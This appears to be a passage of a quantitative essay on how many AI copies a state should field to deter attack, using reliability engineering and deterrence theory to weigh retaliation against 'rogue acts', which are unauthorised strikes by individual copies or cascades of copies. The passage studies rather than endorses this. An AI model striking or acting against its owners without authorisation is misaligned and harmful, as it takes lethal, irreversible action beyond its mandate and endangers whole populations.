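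A Soviet submarine may have come close to such a mistake during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American forces dropped depth charges to make it surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, the commander ordered the crew to ready the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow its launch. Baum and colleagues note that in other accounts the submarine never came close to firing.

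The chance of an unauthorized act grows with the number of copies, even if each copy is careful and loyal. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members want only the common good and can each take an action that affects everyone. They show that if each member acts on their own judgement, the group will take the action more often than it should, which they call the *unilateralist's curse*. Because any member can act alone, the decision falls to whoever values the action most, and that person has probably overestimated it. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winner is often the bidder who most overvalued the prize.

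Suppose that an accident at a power station cuts off all ten copies in a fleet from headquarters and from one another. Nobody has attacked, but each copy has to judge whether somebody has. It sums up its evidence as an alarm score. Scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 if there has been no attack and on 4 if there has. A copy strikes if its score is above 2.33. Individually, each copy does well, striking in only 1% of false alarms and in 95% of real attacks.

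If the copies err independently, the fleet strikes when the highest of the ten scores passes 2.33. In a false alarm, that score averages about 1.5 and passes the threshold in 9.6% of cases. With a hundred copies, each as careful as before, the highest score averages 2.5, which is above the threshold, and 63% of false alarms end in a strike. At one false alarm a year, these figures match those in the first table.

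The owner could bring the fleet's risk back down to 1% per false alarm by requiring stronger evidence, which means raising the threshold to 3.09 for ten copies and 3.72 for a hundred. But a copy that survives a real attack would then recognize it only 82% of the time in the fleet of ten, and 61% in the fleet of a hundred. This lowers each copy's chance of retaliating, because *s* depends partly on recognizing the attack. A second survivor can partly make up for this, since at 82% each, at least one of the two will recognize the attack 97% of the time.

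Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage members of a group from acting alone. A copy that could see nine others staying calm would have good reason to distrust its own high score. But once it has lost contact, it cannot tell whether the others are calm or destroyed, because it would hear nothing either way.

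## The best number of copies when failures are independent

A threat of retaliation deters a rival only if the rival expects to be safer by holding back. In *The Art of Commitment* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling explains that the warning "One more step and I shoot" works only if it carries an unspoken promise not to shoot someone who stops. He adds that an enemy who expects an attack anyway has more reason to attack, and to do so sooner. Defense Priorities (2025), a Washington think tank, compares a country in this position to a person who makes "a desperate grab for the gun".

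Rogue acts weaken that promise. With a hundred copies in the running example, retaliation is practically certain, but a rival that never attacks still has a 63% chance of being struck within the year. That rival gives up whatever it hoped to gain from attacking and gets little safety in return.

*When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on coercion, describes a general version of this problem called the *assurance dilemma*, in which steps that make a state's threat more believable make its promise of restraint less believable. In one of its cases, Iraq in the 1990s, Saddam Hussein's government destroyed its weapons programme and admitted inspectors, though it never disclosed everything. Its leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and chose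 defiance.

That case concerns a demand to give something up, where assurances are hard to demonstrate in advance. Schelling thought assurances were easier to give in deterrence, because each day that the rival stays back and nobody shoots confirms the promise. Each year without a rogue act confirms a fleet's promise in the same way.

Most of the book's examples concern whether the threatening state is sincere, but it also considers sincere governments that lose control of the punishment. Similarly, a fleet's owner could make a sincere promise that a copy then breaks. The promise doesn't have to be perfect, though. According to *When Do Threats Work?*, states accept some risk of undeserved punishment to avoid a worse one. A rival therefore cares about how much attacking would raise the chance of a strike.

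### The deterrent margin

Suppose that a rival decides at the start of a year whether to attack. If it attacks, the chance that at least one copy retaliates is 1 − *q*ⁿ. If it holds back, the chance that at least one copy strikes it during the year anyway is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ, assuming that any rogue act would hit this rival. The *deterrent margin* is the first chance minus the second:

(1 − *q*ⁿ) − [1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ] = (1 − *r*)ⁿ − *q*ⁿ.

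At a margin of 1, a rival that attacked would always face retaliation, and one that held back would never be struck. At 0, a strike is equally likely whether or not the rival attacks, and below 0 the rival is safer if it attacks.

For a single copy, the margin is *s* − *r*. The margin for a fleet of any size has the same sign, so if each copy is more likely to go rogue than to retaliate, adding copies can't make the margin positive.

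In the running example, where *s* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.01, the margin changes as follows.

| Copies | Deterrent margin | Change from the last copy added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | +0.490 |
| 2 | 0.730 | +0.240 |
| 3 | 0.845 | +0.115 |
| 4 | 0.898 | +0.053 |
| 5 | 0.920 | +0.022 |
| 6 | 0.926 | +0.006 |
| 7 | 0.924 | −0.002 |
| 10 | 0.903 | −0.008 |

Six copies are best. The sixth adds 1.6 percentage points to the chance of retaliation and 1.0 to the chance of a rogue act. The seventh adds 0.8 and 0.9 points, respectively, so it does slightly more harm than good.

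Any number of copies from five to eight gives a margin within one point of the best. With more than eight, the margin falls slowly but doesn't level off. It is 0.818 with twenty copies, which is lower than with three, and 0.366 with a hundred, which is lower than with one.

### The same problem in electrical relays

Engineers studied this problem in the 1950s and 1960s, using relays instead of weapons. A relay is a switch that opens or closes when it receives an electrical signal. It can *fail open*, so that no current flows when it should, or *fail short*, so that current flows when it shouldn't. If several relays are wired in parallel, current can pass through any of them. The group fails open only if every relay fails open, but a single relay that fails short will short the group.

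Auburn University's lecture notes on reliability engineering give the reliability of *n* identical relays in parallel as

(1 − *q*ₛ)ⁿ − *q*ₒⁿ,

where *q*ₛ is the chance that a relay fails short and *q*ₒ the chance that it fails open. A copy that an attack disables has failed open, and a copy that goes rogue has failed short. With *q* in place of *q*ₒ and *r* in place of *q*ₛ, the expression is the deterrent margin.

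The formula doesn't mean quite the same thing for relays as it does for copies. In the lecture notes, each relay works, fails open or fails short, and the formula gives the chance that the group works. A copy's two failures belong to different situations, because *q* applies only if there is an attack and *r* matters to the rival's choice only if there isn't one.

*An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems* (Sah 1990) defines reliability in a way that fits a fleet better. The system sometimes receives a command to close and sometimes a command to open, and its reliability is the chance that it closes when commanded to close, minus the chance that it closes when commanded to open. If "close" means "strike", this is the deterrent margin. The paper notes that the same mathematics can describe a committee whose members misjudge both good and bad projects. A fleet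 in which any copy can strike alone is like a committee that approves a project if any one member votes for it.

Moore and Shannon (1956) proved in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays* that enough relays in the right arrangement can make a circuit as reliable as anyone likes, however unreliable the relays are. This seems to contradict the table. Drăgoi, Cowell and colleagues explain in *How Reliable are Compositions of Series and Parallel Networks Compared with Hammocks?* that the method replaces each relay with a network of identical relays. It needs between a hundredth and a thousandth of the extra parts that von Neumann's schemes did.

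Yet in the running example the margin never gets above 0.926. Moore and Shannon's networks also put relays in series on the same path, so one faulty relay can't complete the circuit by itself. When every copy can strike alone, the fleet is like a circuit with only parallel paths, and each added copy brings another chance of a rogue strike.

A purely parallel group therefore has a best number of units. Gell, Okuno and Shinofuji (1976) credit Barlow, Hunter and Proschan (1963) with finding the best number of redundant units when each can fail in two ways.

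### Deriving the best number

To find the peak, treat *n* for a moment as if it could take any value, including fractions. The margin stops rising where its rate of change with respect to *n* is zero:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ ln(1 − *r*) − *q*ⁿ ln *q* = 0.

Moving the second term to the other side and dividing by *q*ⁿ ln(1 − *r*) gives

[(1 − *r*) / *q*]ⁿ = ln *q* / ln(1 − *r*).

Taking logarithms of both sides then gives the best number, *n*₀:

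*n*₀ = ln[ln *q* / ln(1 − *r*)] / ln[(1 − *r*) / *q*].

Auburn University's notes give the same formula for parallel relays. In the running example, ln *q* is −0.693 and ln(1 − *r*) is −0.01005. Their ratio is 69.0, and the logarithm of that is 4.23. The denominator is ln 1.98, or 0.683, so the formula gives 6.2.

Nobody can field 6.2 copies, so the owner has to compare six with seven. A second formula avoids the comparison by asking directly whether the next copy is worth adding. A copy added to a fleet of *n* raises the chance of retaliation by *q*ⁿ*s* and, by the same reasoning, the chance of a rogue act by (1 − *r*)ⁿ*r*. The copy increases the margin as long as

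*q*ⁿ*s* > (1 − *r*)ⁿ*r*.

The left side shrinks faster than the right if *s* is greater than *r*, so once a copy fails this test, every later copy fails it too. Solving for *n* shows that the best number of copies is

ln(*s* / *r*) / ln[(1 − *r*) / *q*],

rounded up. In the running example this is 3.91 / 0.683, or 5.7, which rounds up to six.

### How the answer moves with *s* and *r*

The best number falls as copies become likelier to go rogue. With *s* fixed at 0.5, it works out as follows.

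| Rogue chance per copy (*r*) | Best number of copies | Margin at that number | Chance of a rogue act in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.604 | 27% |
| 0.01 | 6 | 0.926 | 5.9% |
| 0.001 | 9 | 0.989 | 0.9% |
| 0.0001 | 13 | 0.999 | 0.1% |

Each tenfold change in *r* changes the best number of copies by only three or four, because each added copy halves the chance of losing the whole fleet, and a tenfold reduction takes a little over three halvings. An owner who can estimate *r* only to within a factor of ten can therefore still come close to the best number.

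The chance of a rogue act is much more sensitive to *r* than the best number of copies is. If an owner with six copies believes that *r* is 0.001 when it is really 0.01, the chance of a rogue act in a year is 5.9% instead of 0.6%. At *r* = 0.1, it would be 47%. An owner can therefore know roughly how many copies to keep without knowing whether the fleet is safe enough to keep at all.

Mistakes about *s* change the best number of copies more. With *r* at 0.01, an owner whose copies each have a 90% chance of retaliating should keep two, for a margin of 0.970. If the chance is 10%, the best number is 25 and the margin falls to 0.706. Together, those 25 copies have a 22% chance of producing at least one rogue act each year.

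Suppose the owner believes that *s* is 0.5 and keeps six copies, but *s* is actually 0.3. The margin is then 0.824, while ten copies would have given 0.876. When *s* is low, errors in *r* also matter more. At *s* = 0.1, for example, cutting *r* from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the best number of copies from 25 to 45.

In the running example, having slightly too many copies is safer than having slightly too few. The margin is 2.8 points below the best with four copies, but only 0.7 points below with eight. This holds only if an unanswered attack is as bad as a rogue act.

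### When the two failures do different amounts of harm

A planner would rarely give the two failures equal weight. Let *A* be the owner's expected loss each year from leaving an attack unanswered if it has no copies, and let *B* be the loss from a rogue act. (*A* already includes the chance that an attack comes. It leaves out the damage done by the attack itself, which the owner suffers whether or not anyone retaliates.) With *n* copies, the expected loss in a year is

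*Aq*ⁿ + *B*[1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ].

Adding one more copy reduces the first term by *Asq*ⁿ and increases the second by *Br*(1 − *r*)ⁿ. The owner should therefore keep adding copies while

*Asq*ⁿ > *Br*(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

For the running example, the rule gives these results.

| *A* / *B* | Best number of copies |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0 |

When *A* equals *B*, the rule is the same as maximizing the margin. When *A* is a tenth of *B*, the third copy is still worth adding, but the fourth is not. When *A* is a hundredth of *B*, even the first copy does more harm than good.

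The condition for having any copy at all comes from setting *n* to zero:

*As* > *Br*.

With *s* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.01, copies are worth having only if *A* is more than a fiftieth of *B*. Below that ratio, the owner is better off with no copies unless it can get better ones. If *r* were 0.001, three copies would be worth having even at *A* / *B* = 0.01.

Sah's formula also multiplies the harm from each failure by the chance of being in the situation where that failure can happen, and combines the results in a single ratio. Giving both failures equal weight amounts to assuming that they are equally harmful and that the two situations are equally likely. For a fleet, this would mean a 50% chance of an attack every year, far more than most states expect.

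Suppose instead that the yearly chance of an attack is 10%, and that leaving it unanswered would do as much harm as a rogue act. *A* is then 0.1 times that harm and *B* is 0.9 times it, because a rogue act counts only in the nine years out of ten without an attack. The best number of copies is three, but it falls to zero if the chance of an attack is 1%. The first copy becomes worthwhile when the chance reaches about 2%.

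*B* also has to include all the consequences of a rogue act. *Optimisation of parallel systems subject to two modes of failure* (1993) likewise chooses the number of components by cost, but for equipment that is repaired after each failure, whereas a strike on a rival can't be repaired. If the rival strikes back, *B* must include the damage from that strike too, and could easily be larger than the cost of leaving an attack unanswered.

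### Whether answering an attack is worth anything

A serious objection to giving *A* any value is that retaliation can't undo an attack that has already happened. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), observes that the American threat to kill a hundred million Soviet citizens could not physically stop a Soviet attack. If revenge has no value in itself, *A* is zero, and the rule allows no copies.

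One reason to retaliate is to deter future attacks. Schelling notes that reprisals can make an attack a net loss for the attacker, which discourages both the attacker and anyone watching from attacking later. In the fifteenth century, Swiss armies gained political influence from fighting stubbornly, even in battles they lost. Deterring future attacks gives *A* some value if the attack was limited, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, but much less if it destroyed the country that would benefit from the deterrence.

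The stronger reply is that a deterrent works before the attack. Schelling writes that successful threats "are those that do not have to be carried out". A government may have good reason to arrange in advance to retaliate, even if it would have no reason to do so once deterrence had failed. In *The Art of Commitment*, he compares this to burning a bridge behind one's own army so that the enemy can't count on it to retreat, even if retreating would have been sensible.

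A country can remove its own option to back down by automating its response. In 1959, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". By Harriman's account, Khrushchev's colleagues repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling accepted that such displays can impress people, but thought the United States should rely on something better.

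He also set conditions for making retaliation unavoidable. The other side must understand what would happen if it broke the rules, and it must be in control of its own actions. A fleet of AI copies adds another condition, that no copy retaliates when nobody has broken the rules. An owner who can't call off a copy's retaliation may also be unable to stop a copy that retaliates by mistake.

This reply implies that the owner should measure the fleet's benefit by the harm from the attacks it deters. Suppose that a convincing fleet would cut the yearly chance of an attack from 10% to 1%, a drop of nine percentage points, and that a rogue act would do as much harm as an attack. Six copies would add a 5.9% yearly chance of a rogue act, leaving a net benefit of about three points. Three copies, if just as convincing, would add only a 3.0% chance, leaving a net benefit of six points. The owner therefore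 needs to know the smallest number of copies that would convince the rival.

### Deterrence as a threshold

A rival either attacks or doesn't, so a slightly larger margin matters only if it changes the decision. Let *G* be what the rival expects to gain by attacking, before counting retaliation, and let *L* be its loss if the fleet strikes it. Attacking is worth *G* − *L*(1 − *q*ⁿ) on average. Holding back for a year is worth −*L*[1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ]. The second is better if

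(1 − *r*)ⁿ − *q*ⁿ > *G* / *L*.

In words, the fleet deters the rival if the deterrent margin exceeds the rival's gain divided by its loss.

Suppose the gain is 0.8 times the loss. Two copies give a margin of 0.730, which is too small to deter the rival, while three give 0.845, which is enough. Any number from three to 22 would deter this rival, so copies beyond the third add no deterrence and only raise the chance of a rogue act, from 3.0% a year with three copies to 5.9% with six and 20% with 22. The owner should stop at three, even though six would give the largest margin.

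If the gain is 0.95 times the loss, no number of copies is enough, because the margin never exceeds 0.926. Four better copies, with *s* at 0.7, would be enough, because their margin is 0.952. If *s* stays at 0.5, the owner would have to cut *r* to about 0.6% a year and keep seven copies.

The owner probably won't know the rival's gain or loss. If it thinks every ratio of gain to loss between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance that the fleet deters the rival equals the margin, so six copies make deterrence most likely. Going from three copies to six would raise that chance by 8 percentage points and the yearly chance of a rogue act by about 3. Whether that is worthwhile depends again on how much harm a failure of deterrence and a rogue act would each do.

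The rival acts on its own estimates of *s* and *r*, which may differ from the owner's. If it thinks that each copy has only a 30% chance of retaliating, it estimates a margin of 0.627 for three copies, and the margin passes 0.8 only with six. The owner would have to double the fleet, and roughly double the risk of a rogue act, to make up for the rival's doubts. If the rival instead believes that *r* is 0.1, its estimate of the margin never exceeds 0.604, and no number of copies will deter it. An owner with dependable copies therefore has a reason to prove that they are dependable, although the evidence might also help an attacker disable them.

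The ceiling on the margin matters only if the rival keeps its gain even when the fleet retaliates. In Tan's model of a nuclear standoff, the attacker wins the prize only if its first strike disarms the enemy. With *n* copies, the chance of that is *q*ⁿ, so the expected gain shrinks as the fleet grows. If *G* is now the value of the prize itself, the fleet deters the rival if

*G* / *L* < [(1 − *r*) / *q*]ⁿ − 1.

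The right side keeps growing with *n*. In the running example it is 0.98 for one copy, 6.8 for three and 59 for six. A single copy would then deter a rival whose prize was worth 0.95 times its loss, and enough copies would deter any rival, however large the prize. An attacker that wants to seize territory and live in peace afterwards may be in roughly this position, but one that wants to destroy a particular factory achieves its goal even if retaliation follows.

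All these margins look only one year ahead, but a rival that holds back has to live beside the fleet for longer than that. If it counts ten years of possible rogue acts, and thinks that an attack now would end the danger for good, the margin becomes

(1 − *r*)¹⁰ⁿ − *q*ⁿ.

In the running example, the largest value is then 0.615, with three copies. Three copies would deter a rival with a ratio of 0.8 if it looked one year ahead, but not if it looked ten years ahead. To deter it over ten years, the owner would have to cut *r* to about 0.35% a year and keep four or five copies. A rival would be less eager to strike now if it discounted distant risks or expected the owner to rebuild the fleet after an attack.

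## What changes when copies fail together

Six copies were best in the running example, which assumed that copies fail independently. Copies of one AI model are unlikely to do so, because they share the same weights and may also share a power grid, satellite link or supplier. A *common cause* is a single fault or event that makes many copies fail at once. Common causes make retaliation less reliable, but they can either raise or lower the danger of a rogue act.

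### An attack that can disable the whole fleet

Suppose that an attack disables every copy at once with probability *c*, perhaps because the attacker has found a flaw in software that they all run. Otherwise it hits each copy independently, as before. (Earlier, *c* stood for a copy's chance of still having the means to strike.) The chance that at least one copy retaliates is then

(1 − *c*)(1 − *q*ⁿ),

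which never exceeds 1 − *c*. Subtracting the chance of a rogue act gives the deterrent margin. With *s* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.01, it works out as follows.

| Chance that an attack disables every copy (*c*) | Best number of copies | Margin at that number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.926 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.827 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.435 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.058 |

The best number barely moves because *c* affects it only through a logarithm. An added copy now matters only when the attack fails to disable the whole fleet, so it raises the chance of retaliation by (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ*s*. The best number becomes

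ln[(1 − *c*)*s* / *r*] / ln[(1 − *r*) / *q*],

rounded up. At *c* = 0.5, this takes about one copy off the answer but more than half off the margin. An owner who ignored *c* could choose nearly the right number of copies and still have a fleet that deters hardly anyone.

Part of the loss arises because *c* also makes each copy less dependable. At *c* = 0.5, each copy retaliates after only 25% of attacks. But twelve copies this unreliable would still give a margin of 0.855 if they failed independently, so most of the loss comes from the copies failing together.

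Extra copies can't prevent a failure that all copies share. If *c*, the chance of such a failure, is above 1%, no fleet, however large, has a 99% chance of retaliating. Three independent copies would deter a rival whose gain is 0.8 times its loss, but it takes four at *c* = 0.1, and no number is enough at *c* = 0.5. Cutting *c* from 0.1 to 0.05 adds about five points to the margin of a six-copy fleet, while adding a seventh copy would slightly reduce that margin.

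Nuclear engineers found the same limit in the 1970s. *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures* (Apostolakis, 1975) models "fatal shocks", such as earthquakes and explosions, that destroy every unit of a safety system at once. In one example, each channel of a reactor's protection system fails by itself at a rate of 0.1 a year, shocks destroy all the channels at a rate of 0.01 a year, and engineers test the system every 0.1 years. Between tests, the chance that all the channels fail by themselves is 1 in 10,000 with two channels and 1 in 100 million with four. The chance of a fatal shock is 1 in 1,000 in both cases, so adding the third and fourth channels only lowers the total chance of losing every channel from about 1.1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000.

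When copies are unreliable, adding more can still make retaliation more likely after the shared risk dominates. At *c* = 0.1, the shared risk dominates from the fourth copy onwards, yet going from three copies to six raises the chance of retaliation from 79% to 89%. Apostolakis's conclusion that redundancy is meaningless beyond that point is therefore too strong for such a fleet.

The rival may also know more about *c* than the owner does. If it thinks it has found a flaw that disables every copy, it will estimate that *c* is close to 1 and expect no retaliation. The rival may be wrong, but the owner would find that out only after deterrence had failed.

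### Common causes and cascades

Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, divides related failures into two types and illustrates them with jet engine failures. In a *common-external-cause failure*, something outside the units affects them all. In 1982, for example, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. In a *cascading* or *induced failure*, one unit's failure causes another to fail. Apostolakis gives the example of an engine that explodes and disables its neighbour.

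Adding units makes one type more likely but not the other. An aircraft is equally likely to meet an ash cloud whether it has two engines or four, but an engine explosion is about twice as likely with four, because a cascade can start in any of them.

For a fleet, *c* describes the external type. A cascade might begin with the capture of a single copy. Suppose that each copy independently has a 2% chance of falling into the attacker's hands beforehand, and that the attacker can learn from one captured copy how to disable the rest. The fleet can then retaliate only if the attacker has captured none of the copies and at least one survives the attack, which has a probability of

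0.98ⁿ(1 − *q*ⁿ).

At *s* = 0.5, the chance of retaliation peaks at 88% with five copies, then falls to 82% with ten and 13% with a hundred. It would fall this way even if no copy ever went rogue.

Reliability engineers have disagreed about how much common-cause failures undermine redundancy. *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures* (Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais, 2009) reports that several influential articles held that redundancy "backfires" through such failures. Yellman thought that an earlier article had exaggerated the pitfalls. If *c* is fixed, an extra copy may add very little to the chance of retaliation but never lowers it. The chance falls only if failures can spread between copies or if adding copies raises *c*, as Sagan fears backups can.

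### Measuring the shared part

Engineers usually measure common-cause failures with a *beta factor* (β), the fraction of a unit's failures caused by events that make its whole group fail. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) credits the measure to Fleming and notes that it is still the default in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics. Unlike *c*, β divides a fixed failure rate between shared and independent failures, so it separates the effect of failing together from the effect of having worse units.

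The usual formula assumes that failures are rare. Siopa, Garção and Silva (2013), in *Component redundancy allocation in optimal cost preventive maintenance scheduling*, show that it breaks down when they are not: even if every unit were certain to fail, the formula would give the system some chance of working. They propose a weighted average instead. For a fleet in which one survivor is enough, their version gives the chance of losing every copy as

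(1 − β)*q*ⁿ + β*q*.

The second term doesn't contain *n*, so adding copies can't reduce it. With *q* at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the chance of losing all six copies is 6.4%, compared with 1.6% if they failed independently. Adding more copies can't bring the 6.4% below 5%.

Lagos and Ávila put typical beta factors at 1% to 10% for well-designed equipment, and higher when units share an environment, a design or maintenance. In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, NASA's Jones (2025) says that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, and that more than two or three identical units usually add little. That advice applies to units that rarely fail. With β at 0.1 and *q* at 0.5, a fourth copy still cuts the chance of losing the fleet from 16% to 11%.

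American nuclear plants keep some of the best records of redundant equipment failing together. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, report that when a pump in a redundant pair failed to start, the same cause disabled both pumps about 1% of the time. When the cause was environmental, such as fire or debris, the figure was about 3.5%. Common-cause events of all kinds fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020, which leaves analysts with less new data.

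None of these figures applies to an attack. Pumps fail by accident, but an attacker looks for the weakness that will disable the most copies at once. A fleet's beta factor could therefore be small in peacetime and close to 1 against a well-prepared enemy.

Knowing how often two copies fail together isn't enough either, because it doesn't determine how many fail at once. Lagos and Ávila compared several models of a system with 30 components, all set so that when one component failed, any given other component failed with it a fifth of the time. The average number of components lost at the first failure ranged from 1.2 to 6.0 across the models. At one extreme, every shock destroys all the components, while at the other, each shock destroys some and spares the rest. Real shocks can fall in between. *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* (Wyman and Johnson, 1997) describes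 an incident in which 76 of a reactor's 185 supposedly independent control rods failed to insert fully.

### Rogue acts that come all at once

Common causes can lower the chance of a rogue act. Take 100 copies, each with a 1% chance of going rogue in a year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one goes rogue that year is about 63%. If they always act alike, either all of them go rogue or none do, so the chance of any rogue act is 1%, the same as for a single copy.

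Both fleets average one rogue copy a year. The independent fleet has a rogue act in most years, usually by one or two copies. In the fleet whose copies fail together, all 100 go rogue in an average of one year out of 100, and none do in the other 99.

Suppose the rogue chance varies from year to year but is the same for every copy within a year. In half of all years it is zero, and in the other half, perhaps after a bad software update, it is 2%. The average is still 1%. All 100 copies are certain to behave in a good year and have a 13% chance of all behaving in a bad one. The chance of at least one rogue act in a year is therefore 43%, compared with 63% if the rogue chance were 1% every year. Any such variation has this effect, because the chance that all *n* copies behave, (1 − *r*)ⁿ, curves upward as the rogue chance *r* changes, so its average is higher than its value at the average *r*.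 Bay and Yearick (2026) prove a general version of this result in *When More Sampling Hurts*, which studies AI models that attempt the same problem many times.

The *beta-binomial* model covers the ground between full independence and full agreement. In this model, the rogue chance for the year comes from a bell-shaped or lopsided curve called a beta distribution, and the copies then act independently at that rate. (It has no connection with the beta factor.) A single number, ρ (rho), measures the correlation between any two copies, from 0 for independence to 1 for copies that always act alike. If the first *i* copies have behaved all year, the chance that the next one goes rogue is

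*r*(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ + *i*ρ).

Each copy that behaves is evidence of a good year, so it lowers the chance that the next will go rogue. The chance that the whole fleet behaves is the product of each copy's chance of behaving, given that the copies before it did. *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* uses the same idea in a related model of loans that default together.

For 100 copies with *r* at 0.01, the results are as follows.

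| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that at least one goes rogue | Average number acting when any do | Chance that ten or more do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 1.6 | about 1 in 13 million |
| 0.01 | 50% | 2.0 | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 4.9 | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.1% | 20 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 1% | 100 | 1% |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect in a pair of copies, makes a rogue act by ten or more copies about 10,000 times as likely as it would be with no correlation. The chance of such an act is much higher at a correlation of 0.1 than at 1, because moderate correlation produces a fair number of years in which many, but not all, copies act.

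Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, shows how the same correlation can make one kind of failure less likely and another more likely. If two independent events each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 9.75% and the chance of both is 0.25%. With a correlation of about 0.3, the chance of at least one falls to 8.3%, while the chance of both rises to 1.7%. Correlation therefore makes a rogue act less likely, because it takes only one misbehaving copy, and a failure to retaliate more likely, because that requires the loss of every copy. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) likewise warns that for systems built from AI agents, assuming independence overstates the chance of at least one failure and understates the chance that all fail.

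With three or more copies, positive correlation between every pair is not enough for the rule to hold. Li constructs two cases in which three events each have a 50% chance and every pair has a correlation of 0.08. The chance of at least one event is 73% in one case and 96% in the other, compared with 87.5% if the events were independent. The rule holds if the correlation comes from a rate that all the copies share, as in the beta-binomial model.

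Correlation also weakens the evidence from a clean record. Bay and Yearick use a formula from survey research, in which *n* correlated observations reveal as much about an average rate as

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, watching 100 copies for a year is about as informative as watching nine independent copies, and no number of copies is worth more than ten. If copies always act alike, a hundred of them provide one copy-year of evidence per year, however impressive the total looks. An owner who wanted to know *r* would learn more from watching the fleet for longer, or in more varied conditions, than from enlarging it.

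### How the harm grows with the number of strikes

Whether an owner should prefer rare strikes by many copies to frequent strikes by a single copy depends on how the harm grows with the number of copies that strike.

If every strike does the same damage, correlation doesn't change the average harm. The fleet of 100 averages one rogue strike a year whether the copies act separately or together. An owner might still fear the rare year with a hundred strikes more than a hundred years with one strike each, and that is a reason to give extreme losses more weight than they get in the average.

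If the first strike does all the damage, correlation greatly reduces the danger. A single nuclear explosion in a rival's capital might start a full-scale war, after which 99 more rogue strikes would change little. The fleet of independent copies would then be 63 times as dangerous as the fleet whose copies always act alike.

Correlation is harmful if serious damage requires many strikes. A power company may be able to repair one sabotaged substation in a day, but not a hundred. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of launching a rogue cyberattack in a given year, and it takes ten simultaneous attacks to black out a region. Then 100 independent copies would almost never cause a blackout, while 100 copies that always acted alike would have a 1% chance of causing one each year. A rival may also be more likely to accept a single strike as an accident than a coordinated one.

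When the copies share a chance of going rogue and that chance varies, correlation lowers the average harm if each further strike adds less damage than the one before, and raises it if each adds more. This follows from the earlier curvature argument. For six copies in the running example, acting alike is safer unless six strikes at once would do more than about six times the harm of one.

If one surviving copy can retaliate hard enough to deter an attack, the owner wants the copies to survive or fail independently. But if deterrence requires all three copies in a small fleet to survive, it is more reliable when they survive or fail together. When each copy's chance of survival, *s*, is 0.5, all three survive 50% of the time in that case, compared with 12.5% if they are independent.

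### When one rogue strike leads to others

All of this holds only if correlation leaves each copy's average chance of going rogue at 1%. A cascade raises it. Suppose that each of 100 copies has a 1% chance of starting a rogue act by itself, and that the others always follow. The chance of a rogue act is then 63%, as in the independent fleet, but all 100 copies strike when it happens. The average number of rogue strikes rises from one a year to 63.

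One copy's mistaken strike can lead the others to strike without any of them malfunctioning. The rival may hit back, and the remaining copies then correctly detect an attack and retaliate as instructed. The whole fleet has gone to war, though only the first strike was a rogue act. Alternatively, a copy might see another copy strike and take that as evidence of an attack it had missed.

A cascade can be dangerous even if each copy is unlikely to set off any other. Suppose that each copy that strikes has a 0.5% chance of setting off any given other copy. In a fleet of 100, one strike directly causes about 0.5 others on average, and the chain dies out after about two strikes in total. In a fleet of 300, one strike directly causes about 1.5 others, so the chain can grow until more than half the fleet has struck. Cutting the links between copies would stop them from setting one another off directly,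 but one copy's strike could still provoke a response from the rival that sets off the others.

### Both sides together

The four extreme cases in the table show what an owner would want. In each, copies either fail independently or fail all together. The table sets *s* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.01, and it counts a rogue act the same however many copies join in.

| Survival | Rogue acts | Best number of copies | Largest margin |
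|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 6 | 0.926 |
| Independent | All alike | As many as possible | Approaches 0.990 |
| All alike | Independent | 1 | 0.490 |
| All alike | All alike | Any number | 0.490 |

In the ideal fleet, copies survive an attack independently of one another but all behave the same way. Extra copies then raise the chance of retaliation without raising the chance of a rogue act, so the trade-off disappears.

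In practice, a shared design is likely to affect both sides. Suppose that the copies share one fate with probability β, both in surviving an attack and in going rogue, and are otherwise independent. The margin is then

(1 − β)[(1 − *r*)ⁿ − *q*ⁿ] + β(*s* − *r*),

a weighted average of the margin for an independent fleet and the margin for a single copy. The second part doesn't depend on *n*, so the best number is still six. The margin falls from 0.926 to 0.882 when β is 0.1, and to 0.708 when it is 0.5. At β = 0.5, sharing costs a six-copy fleet 24 points of retaliation and saves it only 2.4 points of rogue risk. With more than 70 copies, the balance reverses, because an independent fleet that large is worse than a single copy.

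### Identical or varied copies

Copies of one model in scattered bunkers are close to ideal against bombs, because their locations determine which ones survive and their shared weights lead them to make similar judgments. In a cyberattack, however, an input that crashes one copy may crash them all.

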